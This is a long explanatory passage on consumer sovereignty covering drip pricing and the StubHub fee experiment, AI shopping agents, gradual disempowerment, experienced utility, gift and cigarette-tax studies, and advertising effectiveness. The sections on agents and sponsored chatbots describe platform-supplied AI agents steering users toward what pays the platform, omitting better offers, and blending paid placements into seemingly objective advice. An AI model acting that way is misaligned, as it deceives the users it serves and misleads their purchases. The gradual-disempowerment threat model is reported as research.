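Heidhues and colleagues infer that actively managed funds, whose managers pick investments, are inferior. They argue that otherwise one of these funds would have cut its fees and explained why fees matter. The funds' silence is limited evidence for this, since investors might not have listened to or believed such an explanation. Their model is better evidence of how a bad product could survive than of which products are bad.

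### Learning and advice

Hidden prices can fail if customers learn from their mistakes quickly enough. Suppose each printer owner needs five sets of ink, and the inattentive 60% learn to avoid the expensive ink after buying two. The profit on those two sets brings the printer's price down to £40. An alert buyer who avoids the ink all five times pays £140 in total, less than the £150 an honest rival has to charge, so the hidden price survives. If inattentive customers learn after one set, the printer costs £70 and the alert buyer pays £170, so the honest rival wins.

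Gabaix and Laibson cite evidence that bank customers pay fewer such fees the longer they have held an account. But new customers keep arriving, old ones forget, and firms invent new charges. Gabaix and Laibson suggest that each fee starts out hidden and expensive and becomes cheaper as people find out about it. On this view, customers may eventually learn to avoid any particular fee without hidden fees becoming less common overall.

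Advice has similar limits. A magazine that tests products can tell readers what the ink costs, and unlike the honest printer firm, it does not need them to buy a particular printer. But buyers who cannot judge printers may also struggle to judge advisers. Non-profit advisers are often short of money, and commercial ones may have interests of their own. Personal finance magazines, for example, tend to recommend active investing, which gives readers a reason to keep buying them.

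### Fees at the checkout

The best evidence on hidden fees comes from drip pricing, in which a seller advertises a low price and adds compulsory charges later. In January 2014 StubHub, an American ticket resale website, tried to be more honest than its rivals by showing full prices from the start. Fortune (2015) reported that other resellers were still adding fees at the last minute.

In August 2015 StubHub tested adding its fee late on several million visitors. Blake, Moshary and colleagues (2020) analysed the results in *Price Salience and Product Choice*. Half the visitors, chosen at random, saw full prices throughout. The other half did not see the fee, about 15% of the ticket price, until the checkout. Visitors in the late-fee group who reached the checkout were almost 45% less likely to complete a purchase, but so many more reached it that the group was still 14% more likely to buy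 overall. Those who bought also chose more expensive seats, and StubHub's revenue from the group was about 21% higher. The following month the company went back to adding fees late.

Experience helped only a little, since showing fees late still raised revenue by 15% among people who had visited the site at least ten times before. Everyone saw the full price before paying, so buyers were not simply unaware of it. Blake and colleagues think that showing fees late made tickets harder to compare, and found that people who saw fees late went back to look at other listings more often. Visitors who saw full prices upfront had better information while choosing, so their choices are probably the better guide to what people wanted. However, among people who bought a ticket, those who had seen fees late were slightly less likely to abandon the site over the following year, which is not how people usually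 behave when they feel cheated.

Revealing a fee late does not always raise sales. Blake and colleagues discuss a study of more than 34,000 customers of a German cinema that hid its surcharge for 3D films until the checkout. More customers started to buy, but more dropped out when they saw the full price, and the two effects cancelled out. The results may differ because cinema customers have usually picked a film already, whereas StubHub's customers were comparing many seats at different prices, but two studies are not enough to be sure.

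StubHub's problem differed slightly from the honest printer firm's. Customers can't avoid a compulsory booking fee even if they know about it, so a seller that explains the fee doesn't send them to a bargain elsewhere. But its tickets look more expensive to anyone comparing advertised prices. A law can solve that problem by making every seller show the full price from the start. Since May 2025, a US federal rule has required this for live-event tickets and short-term lodging, and the consumer group Checkbook found that StubHub and Ticketmaster now comply. However, as *Get In, Decide, Prove* (2026) notes, the advertised total can still leave out shipping and government charges, as long as customers see them before they agree to pay.

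Ink is harder to regulate, because its cost depends on how much the customer prints. Gabaix and Laibson thought a printer could carry a prominent label showing the cost per page, but they saw no single figure that would sum up the fees on a bank account. Making information easy to find is not always enough. *Accuracy Is Not Welfare* (2026) cites experiments in which people choosing between index funds often failed to pick the cheapest even when the fees were easier to see. But payday borrowers did change their behaviour when lenders showed them in plain terms how the fees would add up.

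## Two views of markets in which AI agents trade

Hidden fees are profitable because comparing prices is tedious and shoppers have other things to do. An AI agent, which is software that uses an AI model to search, negotiate or buy for someone, could compare prices for them. In October 2026, CBS News wrote in *The AI doom scenario you've never heard of may be the hardest to stop* that big technology companies, including Meta, Google and OpenAI, seemed to release a new AI assistant almost daily.

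Some economists think agents could make buyers far more powerful. Other researchers worry that AI will also take over people's work, and that firms will have less reason to serve people who no longer earn wages.

### Cheaper searching and bargaining

Shahidi, Rusak and colleagues make the hopeful case in *The Coasean Singularity?* (2025). They build on the economist Ronald Coase's 1937 argument that the cost of using markets shapes how people organise business. Buyers have to learn prices, negotiate, write contracts and check that the other side keeps to them, and AI agents could do much of this for very little money.

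The housing market is a good example because it meets the conditions for consumer sovereignty so badly. A family may buy one house in a decade, often from people who deal in property every day. An agent could read every listing and document, draw on millions of earlier sales, and bargain for longer than a person would. Shahidi and colleagues imagine agents that start negotiating summer 2027 rentals in January 2026, with many negotiations going on at once.

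They think the strongest case for agents is in markets where firms profit from customers' mistakes, such as choosing phone contracts that don't suit how they use their phones. In the printer example, 60 of every 100 buyers overlooked the price of ink, and honest pricing won only when fewer than 20 did, so agents would have to shop for just over 40 of those 60. Until then, each buyer the agents helped would raise the price of printers for those who still overlooked the ink.

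If agents consistently bought better products, firms would also have more reason to make what people want and less reason to spend on persuading them. That would weaken Galbraith's complaint about manufactured wants. It might also speed up the kind of change that took years among Kerala's boat builders.

Agents could make it practical to run markets in ways that people now find too laborious. In 1962 the mathematicians David Gale and Lloyd Shapley described a method called deferred acceptance. In a job market, every job seeker ranks the employers and every employer ranks the job seekers. Each job seeker applies to her first choice. Employers provisionally keep the applicants they rank highest, up to the number they have room for, and reject the rest, who apply to their next choices. An employer can still drop someone it kept if an applicant it ranks higher applies later.

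When the applications stop, no job seeker and employer would both prefer each other to their current matches. Job seekers also gain nothing by lying about their rankings. But nobody wants to rank thousands of employers. Shahidi and colleagues think an agent could produce the ranking from a paragraph about what the person wants. It might also pick up preferences the person hadn't mentioned, for example by noticing that a house hunter keeps favouring homes near parks.

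In another of their examples, a job seeker wants to know about maternity leave but fears that asking will count against her. If both sides agree beforehand to let their agents ask every lawful question, and her agent passes only the relevant answers on to her, the employer learns nothing about her from the question.

### Whose agent is it?

These benefits depend on the agent working for its principal, the person or firm it acts for. Shahidi and colleagues distinguish between "bring-your-own" agents, which users control and take from site to site, and "bowling-shoe" agents, which a platform supplies to its visitors as a bowling alley supplies shoes. For example, someone might use an agent built on Anthropic's models to shop at both Walmart and Amazon, or use Amazon's own assistant, Rufus, on Amazon's site.

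A user's own agent can compare platforms and is more likely to put her interests first. But she may have to pay for it, and platforms may slow it down or block it. Some already use lawsuits and terms of service to keep outside agents away from their content. A platform's agent is easier to use and can draw on the platform's private data, but it may steer her towards whatever earns the platform the most, and it may not mention a better offer elsewhere. Agents that other companies offer for free don't completely solve this problem, since Shahidi and colleagues expect that advertising may pay for some of them.

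Even a loyal agent can only help if other firms' agents will deal with it. *The Agentic Economy* (Rothschild, Mobius and colleagues, 2025), a paper from Microsoft Research, separates what agents can do from what companies let them do. Better language models let two agents communicate without a fixed script, but whether an agent may deal with every other agent depends on market power and regulation.

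In a closed market, or "walled garden", a few companies decide which agents can trade, as app stores decide which apps people can install. In 2025, for example, Meta gave businesses on Facebook and Instagram free agents that only users of its platforms could reach. An open market would work more like the web, where any browser can visit any site. A traveller's agent could negotiate directly with a hotel's agent, and booking sites would have to compete harder because customers could easily leave.

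Rothschild and colleagues see advantages in closed markets, whose owners can keep out fraudsters, rate agents and insure users against mistakes. An open market needs common standards that companies and governments agree on, and a way to tell which agents to trust. Walsh, in *Who will own the AI agent economy?*, describes an MIT project called NANDA that is trying to keep the network of agents open and prevent a few corporations from controlling it.

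Rothschild, in *Economists can help ensure the AI disruption brings society to the good place*, warns that platforms could keep their customers by restricting which agents can talk to one another. Switching costs, the money, time or data a customer loses by changing supplier, would then stay high even though the technology could make them very low. With advertising, businesses might pay for access to agents regardless of what the agents' users want, or they might instead spend the money on better products and on proving their quality.

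### New problems for buyers

Shahidi and colleagues do not expect agents to make every market more efficient, partly because agents can cause congestion. Suppose 100 people each apply for five of 50 jobs, and each employer gets ten applications on average. If agents let everyone apply for all 50 jobs, each employer gets 100 applications. A carefully written letter is also no longer a sign that the applicant is keen. Each agent has served its user well, yet employers may find it harder to choose the right person. Shahidi and colleagues expect platforms to respond with charges or limits. The internet company Cloudflare, for instance, already lets website owners charge the AI agents that crawl their sites.

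Another problem is price obfuscation, in which firms make prices hard to compare. As agents get better at comparing prices, firms may make their pricing more complicated. The internet mostly did not bring sellers' prices closer together, though many economists had expected it to.

Agents may raise some prices by finding products that suit people better. If an agent finds exactly the rye loaf a customer likes, she is less likely to switch when its price goes up. Her demand is less elastic, so by Lerner's formula the baker can charge a bigger margin. And if the agent reveals that she would pay £6 for the loaf, he may charge her £6 and leave her no surplus, so a good agent will sometimes have to withhold such information. Shahidi and colleagues treat the overall effect on people's welfare as an open empirical question.

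### Why economies serve people

Kulveit, Douglas and colleagues (2025), in *Gradual Disempowerment*, make the worried case. They agree that today's economy broadly gives people what they want, but argue that it does so because it depends on them. Their argument has six steps:

1. Economies, governments and cultures satisfy people's wants fairly well, but nothing guarantees that they always will.
2. People influence these systems explicitly, by voting or choosing what to buy, and implicitly, because the systems need human work and thought.
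3. If the systems need people less, both kinds of influence weaken and the results may drift away from what people want.
4. Where a system already rewards something harmful, AI may pursue the reward more effectively than people did.
5. Problems in one system make the others worse. A rich company can influence the law, for example, and then use the new law to get richer.
6. If the systems drift far enough together, people lose the power to command resources or influence events, and may eventually be unable to keep themselves alive.

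A cup of coffee illustrates the second step. People in rich countries can reliably buy one because farmers, agricultural scientists, logistics workers and baristas supply it, mostly out of self-interest. The customer can pay for it mainly because she does useful work too. Customers who boycott a brand and baristas who strike influence the coffee trade explicitly. But Kulveit and colleagues think most human influence is implicit, and comes from millions of people doing their jobs and buying what they like without trying to steer anything. They think this influence is easy to overlook because nobody has ever seen an economy without it.

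Suppose AI and robots grow, ship and serve a café's coffee. The baristas can no longer threaten the café with a strike, and they have no wages to spend there. Earlier machines usually left people more complicated work to do. Calculators did the arithmetic, for example, but people still had to decide what to calculate. Kulveit and colleagues argue that AI could eventually do that work too.

Nobody has to want this outcome for it to happen. Kulveit and colleagues expect the kind of selection Alchian described to remove firms that insist on human workers or on having people check every decision. Competition makes bakers serve their customers, but it would then also push those customers out of their jobs.

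### Relative and absolute disempowerment

In the milder outcome, which Kulveit and colleagues call relative disempowerment, people stay rich but steer a shrinking share of the economy. Suppose people spend £70 of every £100 of output, about the proportion in the United States. Output then grows a hundredfold, but people's spending grows only tenfold because they live on investments or government payments instead of wages. They now spend £700 out of £10,000, so they can buy far more than before, but their share has fallen from 70% to 7%. The rest might go on vast computing projects that serve no human purpose. Kulveit and colleagues would consider this an enormous loss even if nobody's standard of living fell, because people could no longer direct the economy's resources to their own ends. *Some Simple Economics of AGI* (2026) describes a similar danger, a "Hollow Economy" in which measured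 activity explodes while people lose control.

In absolute disempowerment, people struggle to get necessities even though the economy as a whole is rich. Suppose AI businesses in the same example bid up the prices of land and energy twentyfold. People with ten times as much money as before could then afford only half as much of either. Firms might also stop growing coffee, or even staple foods, if the land earned more in another use. Entertainment could still be cheap and plentiful, since it needs little besides computing.

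David Duvenaud, a computer scientist who worked on the paper, told 80,000 Hours, a careers organisation, that alignment might not prevent this, even if every AI faithfully served its operators. He expects that many people could first enjoy a long, comfortable period with cheap goods and luxury apartments. The danger would come later, when the machine economy grew large enough to compete with people for land or power.

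His interviewer, Wiblin, asked why people would lose out if they owned all the AI, since the profits would come back to them. Duvenaud answered that the English aristocracy owned the land and had the political connections before the Industrial Revolution, yet mostly missed out on the new wealth. If people owned a machine economy that they neither ran nor understood, others might stop respecting their property rights. He admitted that this was one of the less certain parts of the story, and that people might go on collecting a small share forever.

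Kulveit and colleagues do not think government payments to citizens solve the problem either. A state that taxes its citizens' work needs them to be productive and cooperative. If it instead taxes AI companies and supports its citizens, it has much less need for the people who depend on it.

### Where the two views part

One disagreement is whether agents will stay loyal to their principals. Shahidi and colleagues expect buyers to want faithful agents and to look for evidence of how well agents perform. They also want regulators to stop big firms from shutting rivals out. Duvenaud calls AI that is loyal to ordinary people the biggest reason for hope, but doubts that governments and companies will allow it. For example, a government might not let people have agents that could organise very effective protests against it.

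He also doubts that loyalty would be enough. Makers of online videos may know that clickbait wastes people's time, but those who make something better lose viewers, even if every maker has a loyal AI. The flood of job applications is a similar problem. Shahidi and colleagues think better market rules could solve such problems. Kulveit and colleagues are less confident, because competition also puts pressure on the governments and companies that would have to make the rules.

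The deeper disagreement is about whether people will have money to spend. Shahidi and colleagues set aside the possibility of AI that surpasses people at everything, and they mostly assume that buyers have money. Agents could help with four of the five conditions for consumer sovereignty, but not the fifth, which is having money to spend. Researchers have begun to test agents' loyalty by sending them shopping, but whether people keep their spending power depends on future wages and on who owns the machines.

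## Whether people's purchases show what is good for them

A loyal AI agent buys what its user would have chosen, so it serves her only as well as her own choices would. Economists usually assume that those choices are good for her. Psychologists and economists have tested this assumption and found much more support for it with sweaters than with cigarettes.

### Two meanings of utility

In *Back to Bentham?*, Kahneman, Wakker and Sarin (1997) imagine a man with severe amnesia who owns two toasters. One works normally, and the other gives him a painful shock when he takes out the toast. By the next morning he has forgotten the shock, so he doesn't care which toaster he uses. The toasters have the same decision utility for him, because they carry the same weight in his choice, but very different experienced utility. An economist who saw only his choices would conclude that he didn't mind the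 shocks.

In 1789 the philosopher Jeremy Bentham used "utility" to mean pleasure and pain. Later economists dropped that meaning, partly because they thought nobody could measure feelings and partly because a rational person who wanted to feel good would choose what did so. Kahneman and colleagues disagreed on both points. People can report how they feel from moment to moment, and their reports of pain rise with the strength of an electric shock in much the same way from person to person.

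They define the total experienced utility of an episode as the sum of these momentary feelings:

total utility = ∫ u(t) dt

Here u(t) is how good or bad the person feels at time t, with zero for a neutral feeling. Two hours at +2 followed by one hour at −3 add up to +1. Adding feelings this way requires a scale that measures how much better one feeling is than another. If people can only rank their feelings, researchers first have to convert the ranks into such a scale.

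The formula assumes that adding a neutral period to an episode doesn't change its overall value, that improving any moment never makes the whole worse, and that replacing part of an episode with a better part improves the whole, whatever comes before or after. A strenuous walk is less appealing after a morning of tennis than after a morning at a desk, which seems to contradict the last assumption. Kahneman and colleagues answer that the tennis already affects how the walk feels, so the formula takes it into account.

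Their formula also ignores order. A career that goes from misery to joy gets the same total as one with the same moments in reverse order, though many people would strongly prefer the first. Mitrouchev (2023), in *From Decision Utility to Experienced Utility*, sees philosophical problems both in judging each stretch of time separately and in ignoring when it occurs.

### Choosing more pain

This would matter little for markets if people reliably chose whatever felt best. *When More Pain Is Preferred to Less* (Kahneman, Fredrickson and colleagues, 1993) tested whether they do. Each of 32 male students held one hand in painfully cold water, at 14°C, for 60 seconds. In another trial, he held the other hand in 14°C water for 60 seconds and then for 30 more while the experimenters warmed it to about 15°C without telling him. The warmer water still hurt, but most students found it less painful.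 When asked which trial they would repeat, 22 of the 32 chose the longer one, as did 24 of 37 people in a second experiment.

Suppose pain stays at 8 on a scale from 0 to 14 for the first minute, then falls steadily to 4 over the next half minute. These are round numbers close to the students' own ratings.

| | Short trial | Long trial |
|---|---|---|
| Total pain (intensity × minutes) | 8 | 11 |
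| Worst moment | 8 | 8 |
| Last moment | 8 | 4 |
| Average of worst and last | 8 | 6 |

The long trial contains all the pain of the short one plus some more. But people tend to judge a past episode by roughly averaging its worst moment and its end, and give little weight to its length. The students' individual ratings fit this explanation. Of the 21 whose pain clearly eased at the end, 17 chose the long trial, while the 11 who felt little or no relief split almost evenly.

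There is good evidence that the students made a mistake. Most of them wrongly recalled the long trial as causing less discomfort overall. They generally knew that it had lasted longer but didn't use that knowledge. In other experiments, people who compared hypothetical patterns of pain side by side almost always chose the one with less pain. It might be reasonable to accept half a minute of mild pain for a better memory, since a memory can last for years, but nothing the students said suggested that they were doing this.

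Redelmeier, Katz and Kahneman (2003), in *Memories of colonoscopy*, tested the same idea on 682 patients. For a random half, the doctor left the tip of the instrument still for up to three minutes before removing it, which was uncomfortable but less painful than what usually came before. These patients rated the whole procedure 4.4 out of 10 for discomfort, against 4.9 for the others. Over about the next five years, 53% of them came back for another colonoscopy, compared with 48% of the others, a difference that could easily be chance. It became statistically significant only after the researchers adjusted for the patients' medical history, the reason for the procedure and what the doctor had found. The trial is strong evidence that a gentler ending improves memories, but much weaker evidence that it changes what people do years later.

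A business that depends on returning customers has a reason to leave them with good memories, even if it could have given them a better time. The risk that customers get a worse experience is probably greatest for things they buy rarely and remember vaguely, such as holidays. However, the experiments involved only short, passive episodes, and people might remember longer or more active ones differently.

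### Buying for oneself

An amnesiac buying a toaster would do better if a friend chose it for him. In *Does Consumer Irrationality Trump Consumer Sovereignty?*, Waldfogel (2004) used Christmas and Hanukkah presents to test whether friends and relatives choose better for ordinary buyers than those buyers do for themselves. In January 2002, 202 students at three American universities listed 1,044 gifts they had received and 538 things they had recently bought. For each item, they estimated the price and the smallest sum they would accept to give it up, ignoring sentimental value and assuming they couldn't replace it.

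On average, the students valued their own purchases at $1.43 per dollar spent and their gifts at $1.25. The figure for purchases is above a dollar, as expected, because buyers usually get some consumer surplus. Earlier research had compared the value of gifts only with their price. Waldfogel's comparison with purchases is better because a gift worth exactly what it cost may still be worth less to the recipient than what they would have bought with the money.

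Waldfogel puts the advantage of buying for oneself at about 18%. It shrinks to 11.6% when he compares two items of the same kind, such as sweaters, one bought by a student and one given to the same student. The medians were closer still, at $1.04 for purchases and $1.00 for gifts. Gifts from spouses and other partners did about as well as the students' own purchases, while gifts from in-laws did worst, which suggests that knowing someone well helps a lot.

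This is good evidence for consumer sovereignty in the welfare sense, but only for a limited range of goods. Waldfogel confined his conclusion to familiar things for immediate use, and left out saving for old age and choosing between risky investments. The students may also have overrated things they had picked themselves. The money someone would accept for a sweater is another measure of decision utility, so it shows that students were better than their aunts at getting what they wanted, but not that what they wanted was good for them.

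Cunha (2014), in *Testing Paternalism*, avoided that problem by measuring health in a randomised trial of Mexico's food assistance programme. Some villages received boxes of food and others received cash. Governments often give poor families food because they worry that the families would spend cash badly.

A food box changes what a family eats less than you might expect. A family that spends £100 a month on food and receives a box worth £20 can spend £20 less on groceries and use the money for something else, just as if the government had given it cash. Cunha found that this was true of the Mexican boxes as a whole, since families would have eaten at least that much food anyway. But the boxes held ten items, and families got more of some of them than they would have bought. Women and children who received food had slightly different nutrition as a result, but their health did not improve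 meaningfully more than the health of those whose families received cash. The cash did not lead families to buy unhealthy products either.

Cash is also cheaper to hand out, so the trial is a strong argument for letting these families do their own shopping. It is weaker evidence on whether they chose perfectly, because it compared their choices with a standard box that officials had designed for everyone.

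### When choices and happiness disagree

People don't always choose what they expect to make them happiest. Benjamin, Heffetz and colleagues (2012), in *What Do You Think Would Make You Happier?*, asked 2,699 Americans about imaginary decisions. One decision was between a job that pays $80,000 and leaves time for seven and a half hours of sleep, and a job that pays $140,000 but has awkward hours and leaves time for only six. Respondents were asked which job they would take, which they thought would give them a happier life, or both questions.

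People's answers about which option they would choose and which would make them happier agreed 83% of the time, but the rate ranged from well below half to more than 95% depending on the decision and how the researchers asked. Expected happiness predicted choices better than anything else the researchers measured. When the answers differed, people often chose for the sake of a sense of purpose, control over their lives, their family's happiness or social status. They also chose the option with more money more often than they expected it to make them happier. Agreement was lowest for decisions like those that students considered important in their own lives.

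A person who takes the $140,000 job and expects to be less happy may be making a mistake, perhaps because salaries are easier to compare than sleep. Or she may accept being less happy so she can pay for her children's education. The survey doesn't show which explanation is right, and because the choices were hypothetical, people might choose differently if the jobs were real.

Expected happiness is an unreliable guide to actual happiness. People who chose three weeks of snacks in advance picked a more varied selection than people who chose each week, because they wrongly expected to tire of their favourite. In research that Kahneman and colleagues describe, participants couldn't predict how their liking for ice cream, low-fat yogurt or music would change over a week of repeatedly eating or listening to it. Most people are also surprised to learn that paraplegics aren't always miserable and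 that lottery winners aren't especially happy.

Kahneman and colleagues suggest that when people imagine a change such as becoming paralysed, they think of the moment it happens and forget the ordinary days in the years that follow. The same habit can mislead a buyer who imagines the pleasure of getting a new car but not the much duller experience of owning it.

Smokers often know what is good for them and do something else. Suppose a cigarette gives a smoker pleasure worth 5 now, after subtracting its price, and does harm worth 8 later. If present bias makes her count everything later at half its value, the harm feels like 4 and she smokes. But if someone asks her today about a cigarette tomorrow, she halves both the pleasure and the harm, to 2.5 and 4, and would rather not smoke it. When tomorrow comes, a tax that takes 2 off the pleasure leaves 3, which is less than 4, so the tax helps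 her avoid smoking, as she wanted the day before.

A smoker without present bias can only lose from the tax, because it makes something she likes more expensive. The economists Jonathan Gruber and Sendhil Mullainathan used this difference in *Do Cigarette Taxes Make Smokers Happier?* (2005). They matched cigarette taxes in the United States and Canada with surveys that asked people how happy they were. Because a tax changes who smokes, they estimated how likely each person was to smoke from characteristics such as age and education, rather than looking only at current smokers. In both countries, likely smokers became happier relative to everyone else when taxes rose.

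That is hard to explain if smokers buy what is best for them. The comparison with unlikely smokers removes the effect of anything that cheered up a whole state or province, such as a strong economy, but not of something that happened at the same time and mainly helped the sort of people who smoke. Even if smokers are happier on average, some may be worse off. A smoker who gets pleasure worth 9 from the same cigarette will go on smoking after the tax and be 2 worse off.

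### Who should judge

If purchases are an imperfect guide to welfare, researchers can instead give people beepers that go off during the day and ask them how they feel each time. This would quickly show that the toaster was bad. It also avoids relying on memory, whereas a general question about happiness can lead to the same errors as in the cold-water experiment. Riis and colleagues warn that a patient may spend long periods in a moderately bad mood and still report being happy overall, because brief good moods stand out.

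The main objection to this approach is that people make choices for reasons other than happiness. A father who sits up all night with a sick child isn't doing it to feel happy, and his choice would count as an error if judged by a happiness score. Kahneman and colleagues accept this point and apply their theory only where someone has separately judged that feelings are what matters. That judgment is much easier to accept for a colonoscopy than for a career. According to UCLA Anderson Review's *The Unhappy Quest for a Happiness Index*, Kahneman eventually gave up on happiness.

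In *Beyond Revealed Preference* (2009), Douglas Bernheim and Antonio Rangel judge what is good for people by what they choose, but disregard choices people make while misunderstanding their options. For example, American visitors to Britain sometimes look the wrong way and step in front of a car, which doesn't show that they wanted to be hit. Among the remaining choices, option A counts as better for a person than option B if she never picks B when A is available.

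Their rule easily handles the shopper who overlooks the price of ink, because it doesn't count her choice of printer. It has more trouble with the smoker who plans in the evening not to smoke the next day and then smokes, fully aware of the risks both times. If both choices count, the rule can't rank smoking against not smoking. If only one counts, somebody has to decide which, and that decision determines whether the tax is good or bad for her.

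Robert Sugden thinks economists should stop looking for the choice that reveals what a person truly wants. With Gerardo Infante and Guilhem Lecouteux, he argued in *Preference Purification and the Inner Rational Agent* (2016) that this search assumes a perfectly rational person inside the real one. A diner may take cake when the cake comes first on the counter and fruit when the fruit does. Psychologists can explain both choices without showing that either is a mistake or that the diner has a hidden ranking of cake and fruit.

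Sugden values opportunity itself. On his view, a market serves people well when they can get whatever they want and are willing to pay for, even if they want something different tomorrow. He therefore needs no theory of happiness and no expert to sort good choices from bad ones. But if a smoker buys cigarettes every morning and regrets it every night, Sugden's standard doesn't count the cigarettes as a failure of the market, and it counts a tax on them as a loss. Many smokers would disagree. The standard counts more heavily against hidden fees, since a buyer who can't see the full price doesn't really know what she has the opportunity to buy.

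Abba Lerner would probably have sympathised with Sugden. In the 1972 article where he recalled his teacher, he wrote that he still bristled when people called preferences not genuine because advertising had influenced or even created them, as Galbraith had come close to doing. Lerner objected to somebody else announcing what a person really wants, and the evidence from gifts partly supports him, since even parents and friends chose less well than the students themselves. But his complaint doesn't apply to someone who only supplies information, such as a neighbour who warns the amnesiac about the toaster.

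Kahneman and colleagues did not want officials to take over people's decisions, but they objected to the claim that people should be left alone because they generally know what is good for them. They considered that claim less secure than economists supposed. They thought the value of freedom and the risk that governments would abuse the power to coerce were sounder reasons for leaving people alone. Those reasons apply even to a buyer who chooses badly, so they don't imply that a product is good for people because it sells.

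## What advertising does to choices

People can choose badly on their own, but companies also pay to influence their choices. *TV Advertising Effectiveness and Profitability* (Shapiro, Hitsch and Tuchman, 2021) puts American advertising spending at $256 billion in 2019. Whether that money helps or harms buyers depends partly on why advertisements work, and economists have three rival explanations.

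### Why people respond to advertisements

*The Economic Analysis of Advertising* (Bagwell, 2003) calls these explanations the informative, persuasive and complementary views. On the informative view, which Chicago economists championed in the 1960s, shoppers don't know everything that is on sale, and finding out takes effort. Advertisements let them learn with little effort that a product exists, what it costs or where to get it. If a bakery across town advertises its prices, customers of the local baker learn that they can go elsewhere. Demand for his bread becomes more elastic, so he has to charge less. Advertising also helps new firms find customers.

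The persuasive view, which dominated the first half of the twentieth century, has the opposite implications. In this view, advertisements change people's tastes and convince them that similar loaves are very different. Customers become loyal, demand becomes less elastic, and the price rises. A new baker then has to spend heavily to overcome that loyalty. Galbraith's dependence effect is a broader version of this view. If advertising changes tastes, welfare is hard to judge, because a customer who pays the higher price wants the loaf more than she used to, and economists must decide whether to count her old tastes or her new ones.

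Gary Becker and Kevin Murphy offered a way round that problem in 1993. They treated an advertisement as something people consume along with the product, as they eat popcorn with a film. On this view, advertisements don't change people's tastes, but a buyer may value trainers more after seeing a basketball star wear them. An advertisement is a good if people would pay to see it, and a bad if they have to be paid to watch it. Becker and Murphy thought that television and radio advertisements tend to be bads, and that the programmes compensate viewers and listeners for them. According to Chicago Booth's *Accounting for Tastes*, they argued that many advertisements sell the product even though they make people anxious, envious or guilty.

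Quiggin (2006), in *Becker and Murphy on advertising*, applied their test and concluded that most advertising is a bad. He also pointed out that an advertisement can sell a product by making people discontented with what they already own. Suppose a runner values his old trainers at £40 and a new pair, which costs £60, at £90. Buying would leave him with £30 of value after subtracting the price, so he keeps the old pair. If an advertisement makes him value the new pair at £105, he buys it and ends up with £45, £5 more than before. If an advertisement instead makes him ashamed of his old pair, so that he values it at only £25, he also buys the new pair, but he ends up with £30, £10 less than before. The shop sells one pair either way, so its sales figures don't show which advertisement he saw.

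Bagwell concluded that no single view fits every market. Economists have made more progress in measuring how much advertisements change what people buy.

### Television and search advertisements

The effect of advertising is easy to overestimate because companies advertise most when and where people are already inclined to buy. An ice cream maker that advertises in July will see its sales rise, but much of the increase will come from the hot weather.

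Shapiro and colleagues studied television advertising for 288 brands of packaged consumer goods. Companies buy as much as 80% of their television time well in advance. Later they buy what local stations have left, sometimes in bundles that include slots they didn't particularly want. A brand may therefore run more advertisements in one city than in another for reasons unrelated to how well it is selling there. The researchers compared sales when advertising varied in this way, after allowing for differences between shops, the season, prices and national trends.

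On average, a brand that advertised 10% more sold about 0.2% more (an elasticity of 0.023), counting effects up to a year later. For two thirds of the brands, the effect was statistically indistinguishable from zero. Summaries of earlier studies had put the average elasticity above 0.15, perhaps partly because researchers are more likely to publish large effects. For more than 80% of brands, a little extra advertising in a given week cost more than it earned.

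These results count against the view that companies can make people want whatever they produce, because advertisements with that much power would at least pay for themselves. But the study measured how one brand's advertising affects that brand's sales, so it can't show whether beer commercials together encourage drinking. It would also miss most of the effect of older advertising that made a brand familiar over decades.

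Search advertisements reach people who are already looking for something, and some of them would find the advertiser anyway. *Consumer Heterogeneity and Paid Search Effectiveness* (Blake, Nosko and Tadelis, 2014) reports tests in which eBay, the online marketplace, turned off its search advertisements. In March 2012 eBay stopped paying Yahoo and Microsoft for advertisements that appeared when people searched for eBay by name. It kept 99.5% of the clicks, because people used the free link instead.

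eBay then stopped its other Google search advertisements for 60 days in areas with about 30% of its American traffic. Compared with sales in the rest of the country, sales in these areas fell so little that the advertisements appeared to have added only 0.66%, a difference that could easily be chance. Blake and colleagues estimated that eBay lost 63 cents of every dollar it spent on them. A conventional analysis of spending and sales would have suggested a return of more than 1,400%, because it would have credited the advertisements with purchases by people who, for example, clicked on an advertisement for a guitar but were going to buy one anyway.

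New customers, and those who had bought only one or two things in the previous year, bought more when eBay advertised. Regular customers did not, though they accounted for most of the advertising cost. This fits the informative view, since regular customers already knew what eBay sold.

### Who pays extra for aspirin

An advertisement can have a small average effect on sales but a large effect on the people who know least. If 95 of every 100 customers ignore it and the other five spend 20% more, total sales rise by only 1%. The company may lose money on the advertisement even though it changed what those five people buy. They gain if it taught them something useful, such as that eBay sells guitars, but not if it left them with a false belief about a medicine.

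In 2013 the American pharmacy chain CVS charged $6.29 for 100 Bayer aspirin tablets and $1.99 for 100 of its own, with the same dose and active ingredient. In *Do Pharmacists Buy Bayer?*, Bronnenberg, Dubé and colleagues (2015) studied who pays the extra by matching American households' purchases from 2004 to 2011 with a survey of what people knew and what jobs they did. The average household chose a national brand for 26% of its headache remedy purchases, while pharmacists did so for only 9%.

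Education and income do not fully explain the difference. Nurses knew much more about headache remedies than lawyers did, though lawyers have more schooling and higher pay. Shoppers who could name every active ingredient were 19 percentage points more likely to buy the shop's own brand than those who could name none, even among households with similar incomes that shopped at the same chain in the same area and quarter.

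If pharmacists are right about what headache tablets are worth, many other shoppers overpay. Bronnenberg and colleagues estimate that if everyone chose headache remedies as pharmacists and doctors do, and prices stayed the same, the national brands would lose half their profits before fixed costs and consumers would gain the equivalent of 4% of their spending on these remedies. Expertise made less difference to most food purchases. Chefs bought more own-brand salt, sugar and baking soda than other people, but across 241 kinds of food and drink, being a chef reduced the chance of buying a national brand by only 2% on average.

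People who pay extra for Bayer aspirin may get better headache relief because they believe in it, even though cheaper aspirin contains the same drug. If so, telling them that the drug is the same could leave them worse off.

The study did not measure the effect of advertising directly, and some shoppers may trust Bayer because their parents did. Some suggestive evidence indicated that knowledge made more difference for the health products that companies advertised most. The findings are compatible with the small effects of television advertising, because someone who has believed for thirty years that Bayer is better will probably keep buying it whether or not she sees a commercial this month.

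### Advice from a sponsored chatbot

An AI chatbot can work an advertisement into its advice, whereas a television commercial interrupts the programme and a search advertisement usually sits apart from the ordinary results. *Just Ask for a Table* (Maier, Sopa and colleagues, 2026) reports that Google brought advertising to AI Overviews, the AI-written summaries on its search pages, on desktop computers in May 2025 and extended it to eleven more countries by that December. OpenAI began testing advertisements in ChatGPT in January 2026, and within six weeks they were reportedly bringing in revenue at a rate of about $100 million a year.

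In the United States, such advertising falls under the Federal Trade Commission Act, which bans deceptive practices. *Ads in AI Chatbots?* (Wu, Liu and colleagues, 2026) notes that these can include a ranking that looks objective but depends on payments the company doesn't disclose.

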